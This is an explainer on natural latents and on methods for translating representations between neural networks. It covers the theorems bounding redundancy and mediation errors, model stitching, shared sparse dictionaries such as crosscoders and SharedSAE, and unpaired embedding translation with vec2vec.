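Suppose Alice also distinguishes two shades of red that are unrelated to height. Her latent still mediates, but it is no longer redundant, because the shade can't be inferred from height. Bob could make the same predictions about colour and height with a latent that records only the species, and nobody could recover Alice's shades from it. Agreeing on all predictions therefore doesn't guarantee that every useful distinction can be translated.

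### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, records the median (heads if at least half the flips are heads), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about that median.

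Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine a coin's bias to within about ±0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first batch's median for roughly 6% of coins. That doubt is at most 1 bit per coin, so the average over all coins is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, counting the larger redundancy error twice. Since the first batch leaves no uncertainty about its own median, the inequality above gives a smaller bound of 0 + 0 + 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.04 bits, so this bound is fairly tight.

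The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. They share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of them. An agent who knows the bias can therefore predict the median well, but an agent who knows only the median can't recover the bias.

### Exact natural latents are rare

Gács-Körner common information is a closely related quantity that information theorists had studied decades earlier. To calculate it for the flowers, we draw a line between each colour and each height that occur together in some flower. If all tulips are red, the drawing has two separate pieces, red–short and yellow–tall, and either observable reveals which piece a flower belongs to. The common information is the entropy of this label, which is 1 bit if the species are equally common. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms*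 (2017) notes that common information never exceeds mutual information, and that the two are equal only when the observables are independent given the label, which is also the condition for an exact natural latent.

A single yellow tulip would join the two pieces. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) points out that common information is zero whenever there is only one piece, even if removing a few very unlikely links would split it. If one flower in a million is a yellow tulip, common information falls from 1 bit to 0, although colour still leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the species. A useful theory of shared concepts therefore has to tolerate small errors.

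### What if the agents only roughly agree?

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to relax this to a small KL divergence between the two agents' predictions, but in 2024 they found a counterexample, which they called "tiny mixtures".

Suppose a cable receives a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but she assigns a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in $10^{15}$, to a fault that makes the output random and unrelated to the input. Bob is almost certain that the cable has this fault, and he assigns the same tiny probability to the cable working. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which seems small compared with a million bits.

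Alice can use the input as her latent. It mediates exactly, and in her model it can nearly always be recovered from the output. Bob can use an empty latent, one with a single value, because in his model the input and output are almost independent. Both latents have errors below a billionth of a bit. But Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about the cable, none of which can be recovered from Bob's.

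Separately trained networks rarely make identical predictions, so this is a serious limit. Gaps of 50 bits aren't unusual either, since two language models whose predictions differ by an average of 0.05 bits per token differ by 50 bits over a thousand tokens.

A KL divergence of 50 bits is arguably not small, since a single use of the cable would almost always show which agent was right, and the JS divergence between their predictions is almost 1 bit, its maximum. But the same problem arises when the KL divergence is much smaller. Suppose Alice thinks the cable works 1% of the time and Bob keeps his probability of $2^{-50}$. KL is then 0.42 bits if we average under Alice's model and 0.015 bits if we average under Bob's. Bob's empty latent is still approximately natural. Alice can use a latent that records the message when the output matches the input and "no match" otherwise, with redundancy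 errors of about 0.08 bits. On average, her latent contains about 10,000 bits that Bob's lacks.

This second latent also suggests a remedy. In the original example, both agents could record the message if there is a match and "no match" otherwise. Each agent's errors would be even smaller than with its own latent. The agents would then have the same concept and disagree only about how often a match occurs. Wentworth and Lorell looked for a general version of this remedy. They construct a latent by drawing a new value for each observable, given the others. In the cable example, the agents' latents of this type still contain very different amounts of information, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the cable. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general but loose bound for this construction.

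The remedy matches how people usually handle two incompatible theories. For example, someone unsure whether a cable works considers both possibilities and tests them, rather than adopting concepts that suit only the more likely one.

Others questioned whether concepts should still translate when beliefs differ by 50 bits. Fifty bits of evidence would turn Alice's beliefs into Bob's, and a small amount of evidence can rightly change which concepts someone uses. For example, a short paper on one decisive experiment might lead neuroscientists to describe the brain with different variables, even though the paper contains far less information than the brain activity it explains. This is a good reason not to expect small KL alone to guarantee translation in every case. Besides agreeing in their predictions on average, networks also need to agree in the situations where the concept matters, even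 if those are rare.

### The resampling theorem

Some useful latents fail the redundancy condition because we can't determine their exact value from the observables. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", gives the example of a mirror that may be foggy and skin that may have goose pimples, depending on the temperature. Suppose both change at about the same temperature. Once we have looked at the mirror, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at the skin, and vice versa. But we can't determine from either whether it is 10 or 12 degrees.

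Temperature here is a stochastic natural latent because it mediates between the observables, and once we know one observable, the other adds no information about temperature. A deterministic natural latent meets the stronger condition that each observable determines it. The obvious deterministic replacement is whether the temperature is above or below the point where the mirror changes. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that every approximate stochastic natural latent has a deterministic replacement, because their translation theorem requires a deterministic latent.

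*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) began by resampling the latent, which means discarding its value and drawing a new one from $P(\Lambda\mid X_1)$. The new value depends only on $X_1$, so $X_2$ adds no information about it once we know $X_1$, and one redundancy error is zero. The paper claimed that the other error would be at most $9\varepsilon$ if both of the original redundancy errors, measured with KL, were at most $\varepsilon$.

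The attempted proof replaced the latent with a constant most of the time, which shrank all the errors by the same factor. It then replaced KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance, which is nearly proportional to KL for close distributions, and added up the Hellinger distances between several distributions.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw. The approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1 for each outcome. Shrinking probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.0002 and 0.0001 makes their difference tiny but leaves the ratio at 2. They also gave a numerical counterexample in which the new error was more than ten times the larger original one. In later examples that multiple grew without limit, so no other constant could replace the nine.

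One likely reason for the failure is that KL averages under its first distribution. An outcome that is rare with the original latent may be much more common after resampling, so it can count little toward the original errors but heavily toward the new one. A weaker result does hold for KL. If we resample from $X_1$ and then from $X_2$, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the final one is at most the sum of the KL divergences for the two resamplings done separately. These divergences are all averages under the original distribution, whereas the failed theorem required an average under the resampled one.

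### A proof for Jensen-Shannon divergence

In October 2025, Lorell proved a related theorem with JS in place of KL. Let $P$ be the original distribution of the observables and latent. Let $e_1$ be the JS divergence between $P$ and the distribution $Q$ that we get by resampling the latent from $X_1$. Let $e_2$ be the JS divergence between $P$ and the distribution $S$ that we get by resampling from $X_2$. The mediation error, $e_{\mathrm{med}}$, is the JS divergence between $P$ and the distribution in which the observables are independent given the latent.

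To find how far the new latent is from satisfying the other redundancy condition, we resample $Q$ from $X_2$, which gives a distribution $R$, and compare $Q$ with $R$. The proof goes from one to the other by way of $P$ and $S$, using the square root of JS as the distance:

1. From $Q$ to $P$ is $\sqrt{e_1}$. Direction doesn't matter, because JS is symmetric.
2. From $P$ to $S$ is $\sqrt{e_2}$.
3. From $S$ to $R$ is at most $\sqrt{e_1}$. Resampling $P$ from $X_2$ gives $S$, and doing the same to $Q$ gives $R$. Applying the same averaging to two distributions can't increase the JS divergence between them.

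By the triangle inequality, the direct distance is at most $2\sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_2}$, so the new redundancy error is at most $(2\sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_2})^2$. A similar argument limits the new mediation error to $(2\sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_{\mathrm{med}}})^2$. Neither can exceed the simpler bound

$$5(e_1+e_2+e_{\mathrm{med}}).$$

If all three original errors are 0.01, the detailed bounds are 0.09 and the simple bound is 0.15.

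The proof works because the square root of JS is a metric and so obeys the triangle inequality. Neither KL nor its square root does, so the same argument gives no bound on the KL divergence between $Q$ and $R$.

JS is bounded, so it can't distinguish a latent that misses a few bits of shared information from one that misses a million. Unlike KL, it also doesn't add up over independent variables, and the proofs of the translation theorem rely heavily on this additivity. Lorell left open whether the whole theory should switch to JS.

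### The 2026 result

The original goal turned out to be achievable without the resampling theorem. In August 2026, Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, published a proof found with the help of language models and checked by Lean, a program that verifies proofs. For any two observables with finitely many values and any latent $\Lambda$, there is a deterministic function $\Gamma$ of the observables such that

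$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X_1)+H(\Gamma\mid X_2)\le C\,\big[I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)\big].$$

The right-hand side contains the three errors of the stochastic latent, and the left-hand side contains those of its deterministic replacement. All are KL divergences. The original proof had $C=1771$. Other contributors soon reduced $C$ to 96, showed that it can't be below 1.948, and proved a version for any number of observables.

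The value of $C$ matters in practice. With $C=96$, stochastic errors that total 0.001 bits guarantee a replacement with a total error below 0.1 bits. If they total 0.05 bits, the bound rises to 4.8 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept such as "tulip". If the true constant is close to 2, as Lorell's numerical searches suggest, the bound for 0.05 bits would be only about 0.1 bits.

The theorem also bounds only the sum of the errors. A comment on the proof disproves a stronger version, which would require the replacement to mediate at least as well as the original and would then bound its redundancy error. Suppose $X_1$ is a fair coin flip and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of it. A stochastic latent that reveals $X_1$ only 1% of the time has a small redundancy error and mediates slightly better than a constant does. Any deterministic latent that mediates better than a constant has a redundancy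 error at least 100 times as large, because it can't reveal $X_1$ only some of the time.

### Does the theorem apply to neural networks?

To apply the theorem to two networks, we must first divide their inputs into parts that both networks can use. For photographs, the parts might be the left and right halves. Lighting is often visible in both halves, but a cat may sit entirely in one. "Cat" is then not redundant, and the theorem does not guarantee that it can be translated. Dividing the data into images and captions would suit "cat" better, because we can usually tell from either one alone whether there is a cat.

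The second network's latent must also explain all the dependence between the parts. A classifier can distinguish cats from dogs without recording the weather, although both halves of an outdoor photograph may show it. If its layer discards the weather, the layer doesn't mediate between the halves, and another network's concept of rain may have no counterpart in it. Networks trained to predict one part of their input from another, such as masked autoencoders, are more likely to retain shared information, but a particular layer isn't guaranteed to retain all of it.

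Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists. A layer that stored an encrypted copy of the photograph would mediate perfectly between its two halves, since it would contain everything in both. Every natural latent would be a function of that layer, but finding the function would mean breaking the encryption.

The theorem also concerns only one latent at a time, while networks have many concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles many latents at once, assigning one to each group of observables that share information. For example, one latent might describe a cluster of points and another a larger group that contains several clusters. *A summary of condensation* explains that if two agents both organize their latents optimally, each latent of one is a function of the other's corresponding latent and the other's latents for larger groups. The agreement between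 two natural latents is a special case. Condensation also has a requirement similar to redundancy, which is that a single observation must be enough to determine every latent that applies to it.

No one appears to have published a test of the translation theorem on trained networks. Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and the success of merging networks as signs that concepts converge, but neither line of evidence measures mediation or redundancy. They have tested their method of constructing latents on a simulated normal distribution with 24 variables. The constructed latent had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, compared with 2.139 for the latent that generated the data, and a mediation error of 0.001 bits. In the online discussion of their paper, they wrote that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models was probably confused about it, and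 that they planned to complete the theory first.

A partial test would still be possible. Researchers could take a yes-or-no feature from network A and train three probes to predict it, one from the left half of each photograph, one from the right half, and one from a layer of network B. Each probe's average log loss is an upper estimate of the remaining uncertainty about the feature. For example, the loss might be 0.05 bits for each half and 0.4 bits for B's layer. If the third probe is close to the best possible, the theorem implies that B's layer fails to account for at least 0.3 bits of the information shared by the halves. A loss below 0.1 bits for B's layer would be consistent with the theorem, but it wouldn't show that the layer mediates between the halves, because B may just have learned that feature.

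## How are translations between networks learned and tested?

Natural latents can guarantee that a translation between two networks exists, but they don't supply one. To find a translation, researchers usually show both networks the same inputs and fit a map from one network's activations to the other's.

### Fitting a map to paired activations

The simplest method has four steps:

1. Run the same $n$ inputs through both networks and record one layer of each. This gives two tables, $X$ and $Y$, whose rows correspond.
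2. Subtract each neuron's mean and, often, divide by its standard deviation.
3. Find the matrix $W$ that brings $XW$ as close as possible to $Y$. Least squares gives $W=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$ when the inverse exists.
4. Translate the activations for new inputs and measure how much of the variation in the second network's activations the translation explains.

The last step requires new inputs. A linear map between two layers of 768 neurons has 589,824 adjustable numbers, so when fitted to only 500 paired inputs, it can usually reproduce any target exactly, even random noise.

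An orthogonal map, which can only rotate and reflect, has about half as many adjustable numbers as an unrestricted linear map, so it overfits less. The best-fitting orthogonal map also has a simple formula, $W=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$. Statisticians call this fitting method Procrustes analysis.

In the four-photograph example, an orthogonal map turns network A into its rotated copy B exactly. A linear map also turns A into D, which stretches A's size neuron by a factor of five, but the best orthogonal map explains only 45% of D's variation. If each neuron is first divided by its standard deviation, the stretch disappears and the orthogonal map is exact. A map from C to A explains 80% of A's variation even though C has lost the concept of size, so the average can be high even when a concept is missing.

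### Stitching two networks together

Another test, called stitching, is to run the first part of one network, translate its activations, and feed the result into the later part of the other. Earlier researchers, including Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi in 2015, trained the connecting layer. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) showed that a map fitted to paired activations could often replace the trained layer.

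Researchers trained a linear classifier on the output of each of six pretrained image networks and several language models, then gave each classifier translated activations from other networks. They used about as many pairs as the representation had dimensions. The table gives the average accuracy for two collections of small photographs (CIFAR) and two of text.

| Task | No stitching | No translation | Linear | Orthogonal | Affine |
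|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| TREC, types of question | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| DBpedia, types of article | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The affine map is a linear map plus a constant, fitted by gradient descent instead of the least-squares formula used for the plain linear map. The plain linear map performed worst on all four tasks, probably because least squares overfits when there are only about as many pairs as dimensions.

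Very few pairs are not enough to fit even an orthogonal map well. *Latent Functional Maps* (2024) found that with 50 or fewer pairs, extending them to more inputs with a spectral method before fitting the map helped. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) still uses affine and orthogonal maps to connect pretrained networks without further training.

### Successful stitches without shared concepts

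A stitched network can succeed even if the translation preserves only what the later layers use. The classifiers in the table only had to put each input on the correct side of a few boundaries, so the translation could get much of the other detail wrong.

The two networks may even use different cues. Suppose every cat in a collection is on a sofa and every truck is on a road. The first network records only the background, and the second recognizes shapes. A map from "sofa" to "cat-shaped" and from "road" to "truck-shaped" gives perfect labels, although the networks have no concept in common. A photograph of a cat on a road would expose the difference. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that its modified form of stitching could tell apart networks that relied on different cues better than the standard form could. It also describes a problem discovered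 by Damian Smith and colleagues, which is that a trained connecting layer can exploit a cue that neither network had learned to use.

Stitching can also succeed between layers that researchers expect to differ. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that layers were interchangeable with many more layers than the common view predicts. On that view, each layer discards some detail, so it should be interchangeable with only a few nearby ones. One explanation in the paper is that some networks keep most of the detail throughout. Another possibility is that the connecting layer reconstructs just enough detail to produce the labels.

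*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching. Strong alignment can therefore guarantee a good stitch, but the reverse isn't guaranteed. Better evidence comes from fitting the map without labels and testing it on inputs where the likely cues conflict.

### One dictionary for several networks

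A translation between whole layers doesn't show which features correspond. Matching separately trained SAEs is unreliable because even two SAEs trained on the same network don't learn all the same features. Researchers have therefore trained a single dictionary on several networks, in which each entry is meant to represent the same feature in every network. Each network has its own encoder, which turns activations into a sparse code, and its own decoder, which turns a code back into activations.

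Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder adds the outputs of all the encoders to make one code, from which each decoder reconstructs its own network. Because the networks share this code, they automatically agree on which features are active. If A represents size and B doesn't, A's encoder can still activate "small" in the code, and B then appears to have the feature too. B's decoder might give "small" a vector of nearly zero, which would reveal that B lacks the feature. But if small things in the data are usually indoors, the decoder can give "small" a larger vector because it helps reconstruct B's representation of rooms.

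Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal SAEs in 2025. For each batch of inputs, the method uses the code from one randomly chosen network instead of combining the codes, and every decoder reconstructs its own network's activations from that code. This rewards translation, but a correlation can again look like a shared concept. If trucks usually appear on roads, one entry in the code might respond to roads in network A and help reconstruct network B's activations for trucks.

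In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on four language models with about a billion parameters each. Each model's encoder scores every feature for the same piece of text. SharedSAE scales the scores so that no model dominates, adds them up, and selects the 128 features with the highest totals. Each model keeps its own coefficients for those features, and these coefficients must reconstruct the activations of that model and of the other three. For half of the training steps, the features are selected using only the scores from one random model, so that researchers can later use the dictionary with a single model.

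Ognev and colleagues then replaced each model's activations with their reconstructions and measured the KL divergence from the original next-word predictions to the new ones. The table gives averages over the four models. SPARC is an earlier shared dictionary. For both SharedSAE and SPARC, a single model selected the features.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.274 |
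| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.330 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.515 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 1.534 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.869 |

SharedSAE did only slightly worse than separate SAEs. But this KL divergence compares a model with an altered copy of itself, so a low value means the dictionary describes that model well. It doesn't measure agreement between models.

To measure agreement, Ognev and colleagues found the 50 places in a text where each feature was most active in each model and counted how many places all four models had in common. When the models selected features jointly, the median was 33.5 for SharedSAE and 34 for SPARC. When each model selected alone, the median was 31.5 for SharedSAE and zero for SPARC, compared with 13.5 for separate SAEs matched afterwards. Without joint selection, SPARC's median fell to zero partly because one of the models, Gemma, used only about a quarter of the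 dictionary.

SharedSAE's agreement also comes partly from its training. In a smaller experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement that each code reconstruct the other models. Each model's own reconstruction was almost as good as before, but the typical correlation between a feature's activations in different models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the overlap in top places fell from 20 to 10 out of 50. Dictionaries with much less agreement can therefore describe the models about equally well. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly encourages selecting the same features and giving them correlated strengths, which are two of their three signs of sharing.

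The third sign is shared meaning across models, which the training doesn't target. Automatically written descriptions of features that were clear for at least one model usually remained clear for the others, with an average score of 0.85 out of 1. Only 17% of the descriptions tested were clear enough to enter this comparison. Scores for the features' effects on each model's output correlated at only 0.48 between models, so a feature can have similar triggers in two models but different effects.

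Even so, training B's encoder can produce agreement on new text only if B's activations contain the information needed to predict when a feature will be active in A. SharedSAE is therefore good evidence that many features can be translated, but weaker evidence that each model already treated them as separate concepts before anyone trained a dictionary on it.

### One pair of adapters per model

Translating directly between every pair of ten models would need 90 maps, counting both directions. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) instead connected each model to a common space with one linear map in and one linear map out, plus small neural networks that all the models share. They trained the system to reconstruct each model's representations from those of every other model, and to pull representations of the same text together while pushing those of different texts apart.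 After connecting four source models, they froze the system and added a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its two maps.

Kim and colleagues then trained one SAE in the common space, using only the four source models. Its reconstruction error, as a share of the variance, was 0.132–0.145 on those models and 0.106 on OLMo. For the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. They also compared the sets of inputs that most activated each of 590 candidate features. The median overlap was 0.569, measured as the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of the same size, this means about 73% of each set is in the other.

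OLMo's low error overstates how well the SAE captures OLMo, because it measures only how well the SAE reconstructs the common space and so misses any concepts lost on the way in. Passing OLMo's activations into the common space and back preserved only 73% of their variance, compared with about 98–99% for the source models. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to OLMo's layer having 4,096 dimensions and the common space only 3,072.

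The feature overlap has a similar limitation. Training had already made the states alike before the SAE encoded them, so any encoder would tend to give them similar codes. The 590 candidates are also less than 2% of the dictionary's 32,768 features.

Kim and colleagues had also screened the models in advance. They fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B and tested whether it could pick out the right text from 4,096. The maps for the four candidates they kept succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. Those for the five they rejected, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, succeeded at most 4.7% of the time, so the results describe compatible models. SharedSAE included a smaller Gemma 3 model, so failing this screen doesn't show that a model shares no features with the others.

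A final test replaced one model's activation halfway through the network with a translated activation from another model. The receiving model's next-word prediction then matched its original prediction in 72–88% of cases, more often than the two models normally agreed with each other. But the test replaced only the last token's activation, so the receiving model still had its own activations for all earlier tokens.

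### Four properties of aligned concepts

Dhimoila and colleagues set out to separate the goals that these methods mix together. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be two networks' activations for the same input, let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the encoders, and let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the decoders. Translation means that A's code, passed through B's decoder, gives B's activations. Concept consistency means that both networks have the same code. Each can hold for every input or only in distribution, which gives four properties and four training losses:

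| | For each input | In distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Average of $\lVert D_B(E_A(x_A))-x_B\rVert^2$ | MMD between $D_B(E_A(x_A))$ and $x_B$ |
| Concept consistency | Average of $\lVert E_A(x_A)-E_B(x_B)\rVert^2$ | MMD between $E_A(x_A)$ and $E_B(x_B)$ |

The losses in the last column, based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), don't require paired inputs. To reduce computation, Dhimoila and colleagues compare distributions along one direction at a time, using random directions for activations and individual features for codes.

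If each SAE reconstructs its own network perfectly, concept consistency implies translation. A's code equals B's code, and B's decoder turns B's code into $x_B$, so

$$D_B(E_A(x_A))=D_B(E_B(x_B))=x_B.$$

The reverse also requires B's decoder to always give different results for different codes, because translation ensures only that the decoder gives the same result for both codes. An SAE with more features than dimensions violates this condition in general, although the condition might still hold for the sparse codes that actually occur.

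Suppose "cat" is entry 17 in A's code and entry 40 in B's. If each decoder learns the same cat direction for both entries, translation is perfect even though the codes don't match. Dhimoila and colleagues point out that Universal SAEs can get stuck in this arrangement, because moving "cat" to a common entry would temporarily make reconstruction worse.

Agreement on every input also implies agreement in distribution, but the reverse doesn't follow.

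### A benchmark for translation and consistency

To test the properties separately, Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark called InterVenchA. In one test, they train a probe to recognize a class from a few of A's features, then apply the same weights to the same-numbered features in B. If the probe still works, those features carry the same information in both networks. Other tests remove the features for certain classes and check whether the network stops recognizing those classes but still recognizes the rest. The translation score averages five measures, including reconstruction accuracy, and the consistency score averages three.

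The table gives results for three image networks (a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2 and SigLIP). Every SAE also had the usual reconstruction loss.

| Added training losses | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation, each input | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Consistency, each input | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both, each input | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Translation, in distribution | 0.52 | 0.00 |
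| Consistency, in distribution | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both, in distribution | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| All four, with 1 in 100 inputs paired | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| All four, with 1 in 1,000 inputs paired | 0.60 | 0.54 |

SAEs trained for translation showed little consistency, and those trained for consistency translated no better than those trained for neither. The second result is compatible with the proof, which requires identical codes, because training only makes the codes closer on average. Training for consistency alone also damaged the features, lowering the score for how well the SAEs described their own networks from 0.91 to 0.58.

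Two simulations support the explanation based on surplus features. In one, the dictionary had eight times as many features as dimensions, and training for translation gave a consistency score of zero. In the other, the dictionary had no more features than dimensions, so different codes generally produced different outputs when decoded. Training for translation then put 97.5% of the shared features at the same position in both dictionaries.

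Matching distributions worked as well as using pairs in the first simulation, but in the second it put at most 5% of the shared features at the same position. On real language-model activations, matching the distributions of codes gave a consistency score of 0.29, compared with 0.67 for matching the codes on each input. Distributions can therefore carry some information about which features correspond, but the amount depends on the data.

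Dhimoila and colleagues also tested cycle consistency, which requires a translation from A to B and back to return to its starting point. Other researchers have used this requirement in place of pairs. Adding it to the reconstruction loss gave a translation score of only 0.07 and a consistency score of zero. The SAEs trained for translation on each input translated well but had the worst round trips. Dhimoila and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, the two halves of the round trip can contain any invertible map and its inverse, which cancel out.

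### Do people see the same agreement?

The benchmark relies on probes, so Dhimoila et al. checked it against human judgement. Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives, completed 2,063 trials. In each trial, a volunteer saw the images that most activated a feature in one network and chose which of two sets of images from another network was more similar. One set came from the feature with the same number and the other from a random feature.

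When the SAEs were not trained to align, the volunteers chose the feature with the same number in 51.7% of trials, which is close to chance. They did so in 58.6% of trials for features whose probes transferred badly and 66.5% for features whose probes transferred well. After adjusting for differences between people and between features, the odds of a correct choice were 1.50 times as high for features whose probes transferred well as for those whose probes transferred badly, and 2.75 times as high as for features from SAEs not trained to align.

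This supports the benchmark's ranking. But people still chose the wrong set for a third of the features it rated highly, and they did better than chance on the features it rated poorly. They also saw only the strongest examples, which can make two features look more alike than they are.

### The Coupled SAE and the 1% result

The Coupled SAE uses ordinary SAEs, with separate encoders and decoders for each network, and adds the four losses. Dhimoila and colleagues applied the distributional losses to all the data and the other two only to the small share of inputs that they kept paired. With 1% of inputs paired, it did at least as well as the specialized methods at what each was designed for:

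| Method | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, common code | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Coupled SAE, 1% paired | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The crosscoder's consistency disappeared when each encoder was used alone, much as SPARC's overlap did in Ognev and colleagues' tests. Researchers should therefore measure agreement in a shared dictionary using one network's encoder at a time.

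One percent of the 1.2 million photographs in the image data is still 12,000 pairs. When only 1 in 1,000 photographs were paired, or 1,200, both scores dropped. The language scores didn't drop at 1 in 1,000, but the language data had 50 million tokens, so that fraction still provided 50,000 pairs. The number of pairs may therefore matter more than the percentage.

### Why matching distributions can swap concepts

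Suppose networks A and B each represent 50 animals around −2 and 50 vehicles around 2 on a single neuron, in clusters of the same size and shape. The map $y=x$ translates A into B correctly. The map $y=-x$ swaps the animals and vehicles, but the translated points still form two clusters of 50 in the same places, so their distribution still matches B's. KL, JS, Hellinger, Wasserstein and MMD are therefore zero for both maps.

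A single paired photograph of a cat would be enough to tell the correct map from the wrong one, because the wrong map puts the cat about 4 units from where B has it. More unpaired photographs wouldn't help. Neither would cycle consistency, because swapping twice returns everything to its original place, or comparing distances between photographs, because the swap preserves them. With five interchangeable clusters, there would be 120 possible matchings, and only one would be right.

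Real concepts are rarely so symmetrical. If the collection had 70 animals and 30 vehicles, swapping them would put 70% of the points where B has 30%, and the KL divergence between the cluster shares would be 0.34. Distances can also help when there are more clusters. If cats are close to dogs and far from trucks in both networks, a map that exchanges dogs and trucks changes those distances. Whether translation without pairs is possible therefore depends on how many such irregularities the networks share and whether the training objective is sensitive to them.

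### Translating text embeddings without pairs

Text embeddings seem to have enough of these irregularities. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, which search engines use to find passages with similar meanings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between such models with a method called vec2vec. They trained it on two sets of a million passages, one for each model. Both sets came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers but had no passages in common.

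vec2vec maps both models' embeddings into a common space and out again. Its training combines four requirements:

- A second neural network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail.
- An embedding that goes into the common space and back to its own model should be unchanged.
- So should one that goes to the other model and back.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between passages.

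The swap of two identical clusters would satisfy all four, so the method can work only if the real embeddings are less symmetrical.

Jha and colleagues tested unpaired translation by translating embeddings of new passages and finding the closest of 8,192 real embeddings in the target model. Across 20 directions between five models, the closest embedding was the correct one 82–100% of the time. Six directions were easy because the embeddings matched at least 99% of the time even without translation. In the other 14, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, so the success there is strong evidence that unpaired translation can work.

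Cosine similarity alone would have been a poor test of translation. When vec2vec translated embeddings from the Granite model to the GTE model, the results had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the correct embeddings and identified the right passage 95% of the time. An optimal-transport method had a similarity of 0.85 but almost never identified the right passage.

The translations were less reliable on unfamiliar text. For tweets, most directions still worked well. For medical records, translating from Granite to GTE found the right record only 8% of the time, and from GTR to E5 only 1%, although both were still much better than chance. Medical records resemble one another, so a small error can lead to the wrong one. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. A fully unpaired method would have to choose the best run without using pairs. *mini-vec2vec*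 (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task.

These results may seem to conflict with the failure of unpaired training in the tests by Dhimoila and colleagues, but the two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Jha and colleagues | Dhimoila and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Text embeddings from models trained to capture meaning | Mainly image networks with different kinds of training; also language models and image–text models |
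| Objective without pairs | A network that learns to detect differences, round trips and preserved similarities | MMD along single directions or features; round trips in a separate test |
| What it learns | A dense common space | Sparse codes with numbered features |
| Test | Find the right passage among 8,192 | Reconstruct activations and transfer probes and interventions between features |

Jha and colleagues showed that one unpaired objective can translate one kind of representation, but Dhimoila and colleagues showed that other unpaired objectives fail on other representations. The two results are compatible. The most important difference between the objectives may be that the first preserves similarities, so it compares how whole passages relate to one another. The MMD loss on codes compares features one at a time, so it can't distinguish two features that are active equally often and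 equally strongly. Training vec2vec on the image networks would show whether the objective or the data explains the different results.

The two studies also set different standards for success. vec2vec can find the right passage even if no feature in one model has a single counterpart in the other, because its common space may mix concepts in any way that the output maps can undo. Its success is therefore evidence that it can translate individual inputs. Jha and colleagues did not test concept consistency.
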